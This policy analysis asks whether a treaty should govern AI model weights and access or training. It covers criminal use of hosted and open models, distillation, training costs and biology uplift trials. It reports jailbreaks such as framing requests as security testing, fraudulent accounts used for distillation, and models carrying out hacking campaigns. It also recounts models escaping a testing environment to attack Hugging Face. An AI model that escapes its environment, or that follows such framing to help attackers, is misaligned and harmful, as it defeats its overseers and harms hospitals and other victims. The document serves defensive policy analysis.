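# Treaty duties on AI model weights and model access to prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals

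## How a dangerous AI capability can reach a terrorist or criminal

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could try to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals without regulating AI development. It could require developers to protect finished models from theft, and it could set the terms on which people may use them. How well either duty would work depends on what a model physically is and how a terrorist or criminal would get hold of one.

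### What a model is, and why it copies so easily

The models behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks, which are made of many layers of small, connected calculating units. A model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. The research institute RAND describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The software needed to run a model from its weights is fairly short, and much of it is public, so anyone who has the weights and computers big enough to load them can run and alter the model.

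Training sets the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe two main stages. In pre-training the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and ties up tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the result for particular uses, and it is also where developers teach a model to turn down harmful requests. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. (A model at or near the highest capability of its time is a frontier model.)

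Running a trained model, called inference, takes much less computing than training it. The computer uses the model's weights to produce an answer to a request, without changing them. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model a little further on a chosen set of examples, such as radiology images, and costs far less than the original training.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, while filters that screen requests and answers, and the monitoring of accounts, are separate systems that run on the provider's computers. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights therefore gets only the refusals. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model.

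Copying an AI model costs far less than developing it. Some of the largest models now have close to three trillion weights. At one byte each, that makes about three terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes some hours to copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the weights the end product of the developer's whole investment, so a thief who takes them skips the research altogether. Stolen enriched uranium shows up as a shortfall at the next count, but a developer whose model is copied still has the original and sees nothing missing.

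### What a treaty could attach its duties to

Every arms control or safety agreement needs a treaty object, meaning the thing its duties apply to. For AI, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers the location of chips, the factories that make them, the use of large amounts of computing power, research, the security of weights and the terms of access. The paper prioritizes computing power because it focuses on a coordinated halt. But it also notes that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, rules about training matter less and governance has to address how people run it. Weights and access are the treaty objects for that later stage.

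Treaties bind states, so they do not directly bind criminal gangs or AI companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with this by requiring each member state to make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the convention forbids the state to do. An agreement on model weights or access would need a similar arrangement, in which states make promises to each other, national laws turn those promises into duties for companies, and companies enforce terms on their customers. It would not reach a company in a country that stayed out, unless that company wanted something from the member countries.

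This section covers harm that people do with AI. It excludes incidents in which AI systems act on their own, which got far more attention in 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, announced an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models had broken out of a testing environment. No terrorist or criminal had obtained anything. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, where somebody intends the harm, from malfunctions and loss of control. The remedies also differ, because checking who the customers are does nothing about a system that acts badly on its developer's own premises.

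### Hosted access

A hypothetical gang of six makes its living by breaking into the networks of hospitals and small companies, locking the files and demanding money. The gang has a few hundred thousand dollars and decent hacking skills, but no experience of training AI. Its members want a model that will find software flaws faster than they can. They are seeking uplift, which Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, describes as the difference between what a person could put together from ordinary public sources and what the model supplies.

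The easiest route for a criminal gang is to open an account with a provider that offers hosted access, meaning the model stays on the provider's computers and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider has a chance to stop the gang at sign-up, if it checks who customers are; at each request, when the model may refuse or a filter may block it; and afterwards, when someone reviews the pattern of use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what a developer can still do at this stage: update the filters, revoke access, monitor usage, or shut the system down entirely. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but the altered version stays on the provider's machines, and the provider can delete it.

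Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that probably no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get around safeguards. With its Fable 5 model, the company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to keep customer data for 30 days to detect those that worked.

The same statement describes the clearest case so far of hosted access ending overnight. On June 12, 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, apparently over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Because the company could not separate users by nationality, it disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026)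 reports that by July 1 the government had relaxed the controls and Fable 5 was back worldwide. No treaty required the order, but it passed from state to company to user, as a treaty duty would have to. It was also very blunt, since it cut off Americans, whom it did not target.

Withdrawing the gang's access in this way has two weaknesses. First, a ban applies to an account, and people can open another one or buy access from a reseller. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new ones replacing those the company banned. Second, the gang keeps any answers it has already received, such as a description of a usable flaw in a hospital's software.

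### Published weights

If the provider keeps catching the gang, the gang can turn to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The developer can stop them only by choosing not to publish the weights, and it must make that choice without knowing who will download them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that such models have "no undo button". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never undo the release. The developer also loses sight of what people do with the model after release, so it may not learn that someone has misused it.

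According to Hadley, the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service from July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. For those eleven days, the company could have cut off any user. After that, it could still close accounts on its own service, but anyone with a copy of the weights and the machines to run them could still use the model.

After a model's weights are released, a platform such as Hugging Face can still take them down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual users but a weak one for motivated users, who will find a copy elsewhere. Licence terms can forbid criminal use, but criminals are unlikely to obey them, and Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce them even against better-known users. They cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly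 prohibited.

A model's size is the more useful barrier. The gang can download a frontier open-weight model but cannot run it on the computers it owns. Tse and colleagues conclude that, at the frontier, the risk from open weights is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The gang would therefore probably rent computing power or pay an inference provider, a company that runs open-weight models for customers. The company it pays could then check who its members are and cut them off, but this check fails if the gang can find one careless provider. Hadley calls size a logistics barrier that disappears as soon as anyone with the means serves a model with its refusals removed from a permissive jurisdiction. The gang's lack of expertise may not hold it back for long either, since one skilled person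 can remove a model's refusals and share the altered version with everyone else.

### Stolen and leaked weights

Developers keep the weights of many of the strongest models private, so a terrorist or criminal needs someone to steal or leak them. That could be an outside hacker, an employee with a grudge, or someone careless. The developer and whoever runs its data centers can prevent this, but they can't undo it once the weights are out.

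As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they did not find this reassuring. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Data centers may not withstand the most capable attackers, who are mostly states. A group of six extortionists lacks that capability and is more likely to get a copy that someone else took and then sold, posted or passed on.

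A state might give the capability to a terrorist or criminal group. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that governments already deliberately transfer military capabilities to armed groups that fight for them, and says they could do the same with AI capabilities. This is the simplest case legally, because a treaty can directly bind the state that hands over the weights, but proving the transfer would be difficult.

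Once weights are stolen, the situation resembles publication, with some differences. A thief who keeps the file secret may hold the only copy outside the provider's control, and police who move quickly could in principle seize it, although they would have no way to know that it was the only one. But theft gives the gang a frontier model without the wait for open-weight developers to catch up, which the research institute Epoch AI, cited by Zhang, estimates at six months to a year. The provider's filters and account monitoring run on its own computers, so they don't cover the stolen copy, and there is no responsible publisher to complain to.

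### Distillation

A developer can copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". This is a normal technique that companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues mention a DeepSeek model whose fine-tuning on another model's output reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting the cost of pre-training the student.

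Distillation also works on a competitor's model, through ordinary hosted access. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Only the provider can stop this, and only while the questions are still coming in. This is difficult because each question may look harmless on its own. The provider has to recognize a pattern of tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before the student model was released. When Anthropic then released a newer Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

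So distillation begins as access that a provider can withdraw and ends as weights that it cannot. Closing the accounts stops further copying and does nothing to the student. Anthropic adds that a student made this way is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. (Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible enough: a student learns what its training examples contain, and somebody who is after coding skill has little reason to collect refusals.)

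The extortion gang probably wouldn't do this itself at any scale, because it would need a decent model to start from, many accounts, chips and people who know how to train models. It is more likely to be a customer, or to download the student model after a company has published it.

### Training a model of one's own

The gang's remaining option is to train its own model. It would need hundreds of millions of dollars, tens of thousands of scarce chips, a very large body of data and a team of specialists, and it would have to keep the project secret for the weeks or months that pre-training takes. Chip makers, cloud companies and governments that monitor large data centers would all have a chance to notice, and much more time to do so than with a download or a theft. If the gang succeeded, nobody outside it could cut off its access to the model. The police could raid the data center, but that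 would not remove any copies stored elsewhere.

These costs could fall. Barnett and colleagues warn that better algorithms could reduce the computing power that dangerous activities require, perhaps far enough that consumer hardware becomes a concern. For now, a gang with a few hundred thousand dollars has no reason to train its own model, because it can rent, download or buy one that someone else has trained.

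## Why this misuse is tied to access and not to training

The case for a treaty about weights and access, and not about training, runs in four steps:

1. Terrorists and criminals cannot afford to train frontier models.
2. They do harm by using a model that someone else trained.
3. The same training run can lead to a tightly held model or to one that anyone can download.
4. So a duty on access separates dangerous outcomes from harmless ones, while a duty on training does not.

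The argument that this misuse is tied to access and not to training mostly works for today's general-purpose models, though cheap biology models are an exception. Its conclusion is too strong, because a limit on training can stop a dangerous capability from existing at all.

### Whether terrorists and criminals can afford to train

Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of training GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023, at more than $100 million. Frontier developers now spend far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though this presumably covers running models for customers as well as training them.

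The final training run is only a small part of what a developer spends. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

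A latecomer can skip some of this, because it can see what worked for others. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed a year's R&D computing bills of $141 million and $216 million when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu put the share for final runs at 22.6% and 12.3%, which makes roughly $32 million and $27 million for a year's worth of models. (They caution that three companies are too few to show that followers really do save on experiments.)

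At those prices, money alone would not stop everyone, since a large drug cartel could probably raise $200 million. But it would also need researchers and thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* estimated in 2024 that staff made up 29–49% of development costs. A cartel could try to rent the chips from cloud companies, as MiniMax did for all of its R&D computing, but those companies can ask who it is and why it wants so many chips for so long. So the claim holds for frontier models, and it rests on staff, chips and the risk of discovery at least as much as on cost.

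This argument is weaker for models that are no longer at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. That growth keeps putting frontier training further out of reach, but the capabilities a criminal needs do not increase with it. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software today will still find some of them in three years, when it is far behind the frontier and many more developers can build its equal. Epoch AI dates the first notable model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to February 2025, and projects from the trend about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

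### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper to train

Suppose a model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it is $100 million / r^t, so it reaches $1 million when t = log(100) / log(r). If the cost falls to a third each year, that takes 4.2 years.

The threefold rate comes from older research, which covered 2012 to 2023 and left out post-training, and newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess was that the training compute (computing power) needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Two months earlier, Aaron Scher had estimated 20 times, with an interval of 2 to 200, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence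 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. Scher looked only at the models that had reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, which suits the present question because a latecomer would copy the most efficient training method available.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Where the rate comes from | Time for $100 million to become $1 million |
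|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of both ranges | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | The assumption above | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 years |
| 20 times | MIRI, central expectation | 1.5 years |
| 50 times | Epoch AI, high end | 1.2 years |
| 200 times | MIRI, high end | 10 months |

The newer best guess shortens the 4.2 years to two, but that figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Ho calls the evidence shoddy, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used and the estimates he collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also arrives at a median of about ten, from cases between 2 and 400, by a method it describes as quite unreliable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still relies on a lower estimate, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months. At that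 pace, the hundredfold fall takes 4.7 years.

The rates also measure compute, not the money a gang would need. Falling chip prices shorten the wait, but the costs of skilled staff and good data don't fall in the same way. A small trainer may also never achieve the headline rate. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the thesis that most of the measured progress comes from a handful of methods like this, which help mainly at large scale. If that is right, somebody with $1 million to spend gains less from the progress than the frontier companies do. Ho attributes much of the remaining gain to better training data, including data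 that stronger models generate (distillation is one form of this). To that extent, cheap training depends on access to somebody else's model.

Even at the fastest rate in the table, training costs fall slowly compared with how soon comparable models are published. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so after four months the gang can download a comparable model for free. Over the same period, a $100 million training bill falls to about $46 million if costs drop tenfold a year, and to about $17 million if they drop 200-fold.

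Using a model is also getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the price of a given level of performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. This price is separate from the cost of training, and developers can raise one to lower the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can make a model about ten times cheaper to run. So a company may spend more on training to make its model cheaper to use, which gives a criminal even less reason to train one.

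If a treaty succeeds in keeping weights private, criminals can no longer download them for free, and the falling cost of training starts to matter. A gang with $300,000 and the necessary expertise would wait about 5.3 years for a $100 million capability to come within its budget if training costs fell threefold a year, or about 2.5 years if they fell tenfold. A duty on access would therefore delay criminals' use of each capability by a few years, in which hospitals and software companies could repair the flaws that a model can find.

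A limit on training loses its effect in the same way. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) makes the strongest recent case for regulating training, but concedes that governments would have to keep lowering a compute threshold as methods improve. He expects that regulation through compute would no longer be feasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He proposes restricting the research that makes training more efficient, which would demand much more of states than a rule about who may use a model.

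### Biology models that a small team can train

The estimates so far concern general-purpose models, but biologists also use specialized models trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures. Participants at a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on saw dangers in both. General-purpose models make biological knowledge easier to use for a wider range of people, possibly including malicious ones, while specialized tools may increase what already sophisticated actors can do.

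Some of the specialized tools are cheap to train. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost around $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. In four months, three graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 2's successor. Neither model is a weapon, but the extortion gang's budget would cover several training runs of this size, so the claim that terrorists and criminals cannot afford to train models does not hold for this class.

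Data may still hold them back. The public collection of protein structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. Righetti and colleagues think data may also be a strong bottleneck for harmful abilities, but they say they are unsure and expect the answer to vary between biological problems. Making a weapon also takes much more than a trained model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the risk depends on what the AI can do, the user's expertise and intent, and access to laboratory tools and materials.

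A limit on training compute would miss most of these models. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead found in 2024 that only three publicly known models exceeded the US reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences. He also doubts that compute is a good indicator of how dangerous such a tool is.

An access duty also has problems. Halstead notes that research groups in many countries build these tools and publish the vast majority of the leading ones. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, says that managed access, which gives users different capabilities according to their risk and verified need, would cost more than academic groups can afford. Restricting a tool also may not keep its abilities scarce. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an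 industry body, warns that general-purpose AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software.

That leaves duties that apply at later steps. Halstead wants governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers' orders. Righetti and colleagues want the same, and would also secure the most dangerous data on pathogens. They still recommend customer checks for powerful biology models, but as one of several safeguards. Access to general-purpose models matters too. In 2024 Halstead thought scientific novices were unlikely to use biology tools successfully because they lacked the scientific and programming skills. Righetti and colleagues report that general-purpose AI agents can now operate such tools for people. The company that hosts the agent can check who is using it, even where nobody controls the biology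 tool.

### One training run with two possible outcomes

The argument for regulating access is most convincing in the case of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI ran the model as a hosted service for eleven days in July 2026 and then published the weights. Publication didn't change the training run, so a treaty rule about the size of the run, the number of chips or a license to train would have treated the model identically before and after, even though the gang could download it only after.

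Once a model becomes public, that can't be reversed, but keeping it tightly held takes constant effort because there are many copies to guard. Barnett notes that developers routinely spread copies of a model across many chips during training and save numerous intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone could in principle read the weights off the hardware through side channels, which are physical signals such as a chip's power use, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so no one can yet prove to another government that every copy is gone. An access duty therefore has to hold for as long as the model stays dangerous, whereas a model that was never trained doesn't need guarding.

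Deliberate transfer by a state is a related difficulty. If a government gives a model to an armed group, the group is still using something that others trained, so the second step of the argument still holds. But customer checks are useless when the supplier wants the customer to have the model. The transfer may also involve only handing over a hard drive, which is far harder for other governments to detect than a training run on tens of thousands of chips. A limit on training therefore has a real advantage against a state that intends to cheat. However, the transfer helps the group only if the state's model is better than what the group could download anyway, and few states have such a model.

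### What a limit on training would prevent

A duty on training can work even though, as the fourth step holds, it does not separate dangerous outcomes from harmless ones. Barnett and colleagues observe that authorities could prevent a model from spreading by preventing anyone from training it. Barnett's later paper adds a practical reason to act then. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train a frontier model, but anyone can then run it on a single cluster with only a few. Inspectors can watch a limited number of huge data centers, but once a dangerous model has spread, they would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

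A model that can find security flaws for a gang extorting a hospital can also find them for the hospital's own security staff, and a limit on training keeps it from both. An access duty is meant to let the hospital use the model while keeping it from the gang. Where most uses are legitimate, this is worth doing even if a good deal of misuse gets through.

Training limits can also miss capable models. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model, as Epoch AI explained in September 2025. A cap set just below GPT-4.5's training compute would have allowed GPT-5. A cap also doesn't restrict models that already exist. Barnett would let people keep running those because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. He is thinking of threats on the scale of human extinction, but a model can be far less dangerous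 than that and still be very useful to an extortionist.

Barnett and Scher (2025) would prefer to stop frontier training altogether, but their comparison of four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also supports the argument. They rate the danger of misuse "Low" both under a global halt and under a United States national project that races to build the most powerful AI it can while keeping it from spreading. They rate the danger of loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, "Low" under the halt but "High" under the national project. In a world like the present one, with light regulation and open release, they rate both dangers "High".

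These ratings are judgments and are not based on measurements. But Barnett and Scher want the halt, so they had no motive to overrate the alternative, and their ratings imply that stopping the spread is enough to deal with misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) divides the problem similarly, with threats of sabotage to restrain rival states and nonproliferation to deal with rogue actors.

Barnett and colleagues also conclude that most plans for a halt require securing model weights and restricting open release. A treaty that limits training would still need duties on weights and access, at least for the models that already exist when it takes effect.

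### When training is the right treaty object

Whether to restrict access to a model or prevent its training depends mainly on how much damage one escaped copy could do. A duty that keeps a model from nine groups in ten prevents most of the harm if the model makes extortion somewhat easier, but it fails if the model would let a small group start a pandemic. Because no one can recall a copy or prove its deletion, an access duty cannot guarantee that every such group is kept out, and governments would do better not to let anyone train a model that dangerous.

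Governments would have to set a training limit early, because it works only before the capability exists and while reaching it takes a cluster large enough for inspectors to find. Barnett admits that nobody currently knows what a system will be able to do before it is trained. Governments would therefore have to set the limit cautiously, and would sometimes block a model that was harmless or very useful. Blocking such models is easier to justify when the limit targets an ability with few legitimate users than when it targets general programming skill.

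Limiting training is also the right approach when the danger comes from the government that owns the model or from the system itself, rather than from customers. In criminal hacking, the danger does come from customers. Models that can help the extortion gang are already on the market, and a limit on future training would not remove them.

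## What is known about misuse by each route

Criminal hackers who use AI seem to rely mostly on cheap open-weight models or on hosted access bought from illicit resellers. A good deal of evidence supports this, although it shows which models the hackers use more clearly than how much damage they do. The evidence on biological weapons comes from experiments, and there is hardly any evidence on terrorism.

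### The models that criminal hackers use

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), its officials said that attackers combine automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (The resellers sell on access that has slipped past a provider's customer checks.)

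The NCSC calls this software an agentic offensive framework. Its makers designed it for security testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. The operator sets a goal, and the framework splits it into steps, carries them out and uses the results to select the next step. It does this against many targets at once. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets, as The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) notes.

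The best-known framework, ARTEX, appeared in July 2026. It has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to a model of their choice. In a November 13 alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) listed Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi among the options. Attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI says this is because these models are capable and cheap, and showed no visible guardrails when the user described the work as security testing.

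So the attackers didn't need an elaborate jailbreak. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that the safeguards of such older models are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who meets a refusal can start a new session. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

The attackers may have used DeepSeek's models without downloading the published weights. The FBI alert refers to "external LLM providers", which suggests that many of them paid DeepSeek, or another company that hosts its models, for access. If so, some of what officials describe as misuse of open models went through companies that could have closed the attackers' accounts, and a treaty duty on hosting companies would reach those attackers.

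### How much harm the attacks have done

The clearest criminal case in the FBI alert is a set of financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions. The attackers used ARTEX and took personal information about some 67,000 people. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina that is close to what the extortion gang in the earlier sections wants. The attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

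Beyond individual cases, the record is vague. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations, but it gave no count and did not separate attempts from break-ins. Then, on December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the agencies attacked or the groups responsible, and announced no arrests.

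Security companies have tried to measure the spread of ARTEX by counting its consoles, the web pages from which operators control it. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reported 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool, 1,608 of them live. A later count, which ran from the start of June to late November, put the total at 8,427. Most of them, 7,596, were new since October 8, when the developer withdrew the code. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

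These counts are a poor guide to the number of criminals. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) cautions that many consoles belong to researchers and security testers, and that a console that moves to a new internet address is counted twice. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less. News coverage of the tool probably led many curious professionals to try it, which may explain some of the growth.

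### What hackers gain

The British and American agencies give different accounts of what attackers gain from AI tools. The NCSC says that attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI says in its alert that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against many targets at once.

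Both can be right, because they concern different attackers. An extortion gang already knows how to break into a badly maintained network, so AI lets it try fifty hospitals in the time it used to spend on one. Someone with no hacking experience gains the skill to break in. The help to gangs may well be worse for hospitals, since competent gangs also know how to make money from a break-in.

How much attackers gain also depends on how well the victim is defended. The NCSC says that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the frameworks are noisy enough on a network for defenders to detect easily, though future versions may be stealthier. Open models have been weaker at the harder task of finding previously unknown flaws. An evaluation cited by Lawfare found Kimi 2.5 competitive with the closed frontier models of its time on structured security tasks,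 but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws.

Early in November, officials pointed to a surge of flaws that software makers had found and fixed, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. The two accounts may be consistent, because the later rise came from attacks on old, familiar weaknesses, which cheap models handle well.

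### Criminals and state-backed groups

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they catch, and many of the most detailed cases involve governments. Customer checks may work against a gang, but they are less effective against an intelligence service, which can invent convincing customers.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes the case closest to the extortion gang. A criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, but only after the attacks.

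In November 2025, Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about thirty targets and broken into a few of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, though it also hampered the operation by reporting login details that did not work.

Google's *AI Threat Tracker* of the same month describes a case between hosted and open-weight use. A Russian military intelligence group sent targets in Ukraine malware that requested its instructions from Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's programming interface, not through a copy on the group's own machines.

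The state-backed groups that adopted ARTEX in 2026 worked at a larger scale. Microsoft attributed a compromise of customers of the software company ConnectWise to a group it calls Storm-0940. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another group, which ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model.

| Attacker | Model and route | Reported result |
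|---|---|---|
| Lone extortionist, 2025 | Claude, hosted | Data theft from at least 17 organizations |
| Attackers on South Korean finance, 2026 | ARTEX, model not stated | Data on about 67,000 people |
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Claude, hosted | About 30 targets, a few break-ins |
| Russian military intelligence, 2025 | Qwen, open weights on a hosted service | Use against targets in Ukraine |
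| Storm-0940 (China-aligned), 2026 | ARTEX, model not stated | Attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organizations' cloud systems |
| Vapor Panda (China-based), 2026 | ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model | More than 200 targets, malware at nine |

None of these attackers is known to have used stolen weights or a model it built itself. Even state-backed groups used products that anyone could rent or download. This fits the argument that misuse depends on access, but it also means protecting the weights of closed models would not have prevented any of these attacks.

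OpenAI's experience suggests that malicious users gained modestly from AI, at least up to late 2025. The company reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that these networks mostly added AI to methods they already used. That finding may no longer hold for hacking, because the frameworks of 2026 automate much more of the work.

### Biological weapons

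Researchers study biological misuse mainly through uplift trials. They give some volunteers access to an AI model and others access only to the internet, then compare how well the two groups do on tasks related to the dangerous work. Unlike a threat report, such a trial has a comparison group, so it can show what the model added.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the most realistic trial, which took place in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models between June and August 2025. The novices attempted five tasks that together resemble a process virologists use. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

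That is about four people against five, which is far too few to tell whether the models helped. The results on individual tasks are more informative. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and a pooled estimate put its success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a more than twofold gain.

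The effect was much larger on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also worked on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

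Anthropic ran a smaller trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of the model without safeguards. Expert graders gave the internet-only group an average of 25% and the group with the model 63%, each with an uncertainty of about 13 points. The groups had only eight to ten people each, and someone with a good written plan would still have much to do to acquire a weapon.

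Together the trials suggest that the models of 2025 helped novices a lot with knowledge and planning, and much less with laboratory work. The laboratory result may understate how much current models can help, because models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025 and novices may also have become better at using them.

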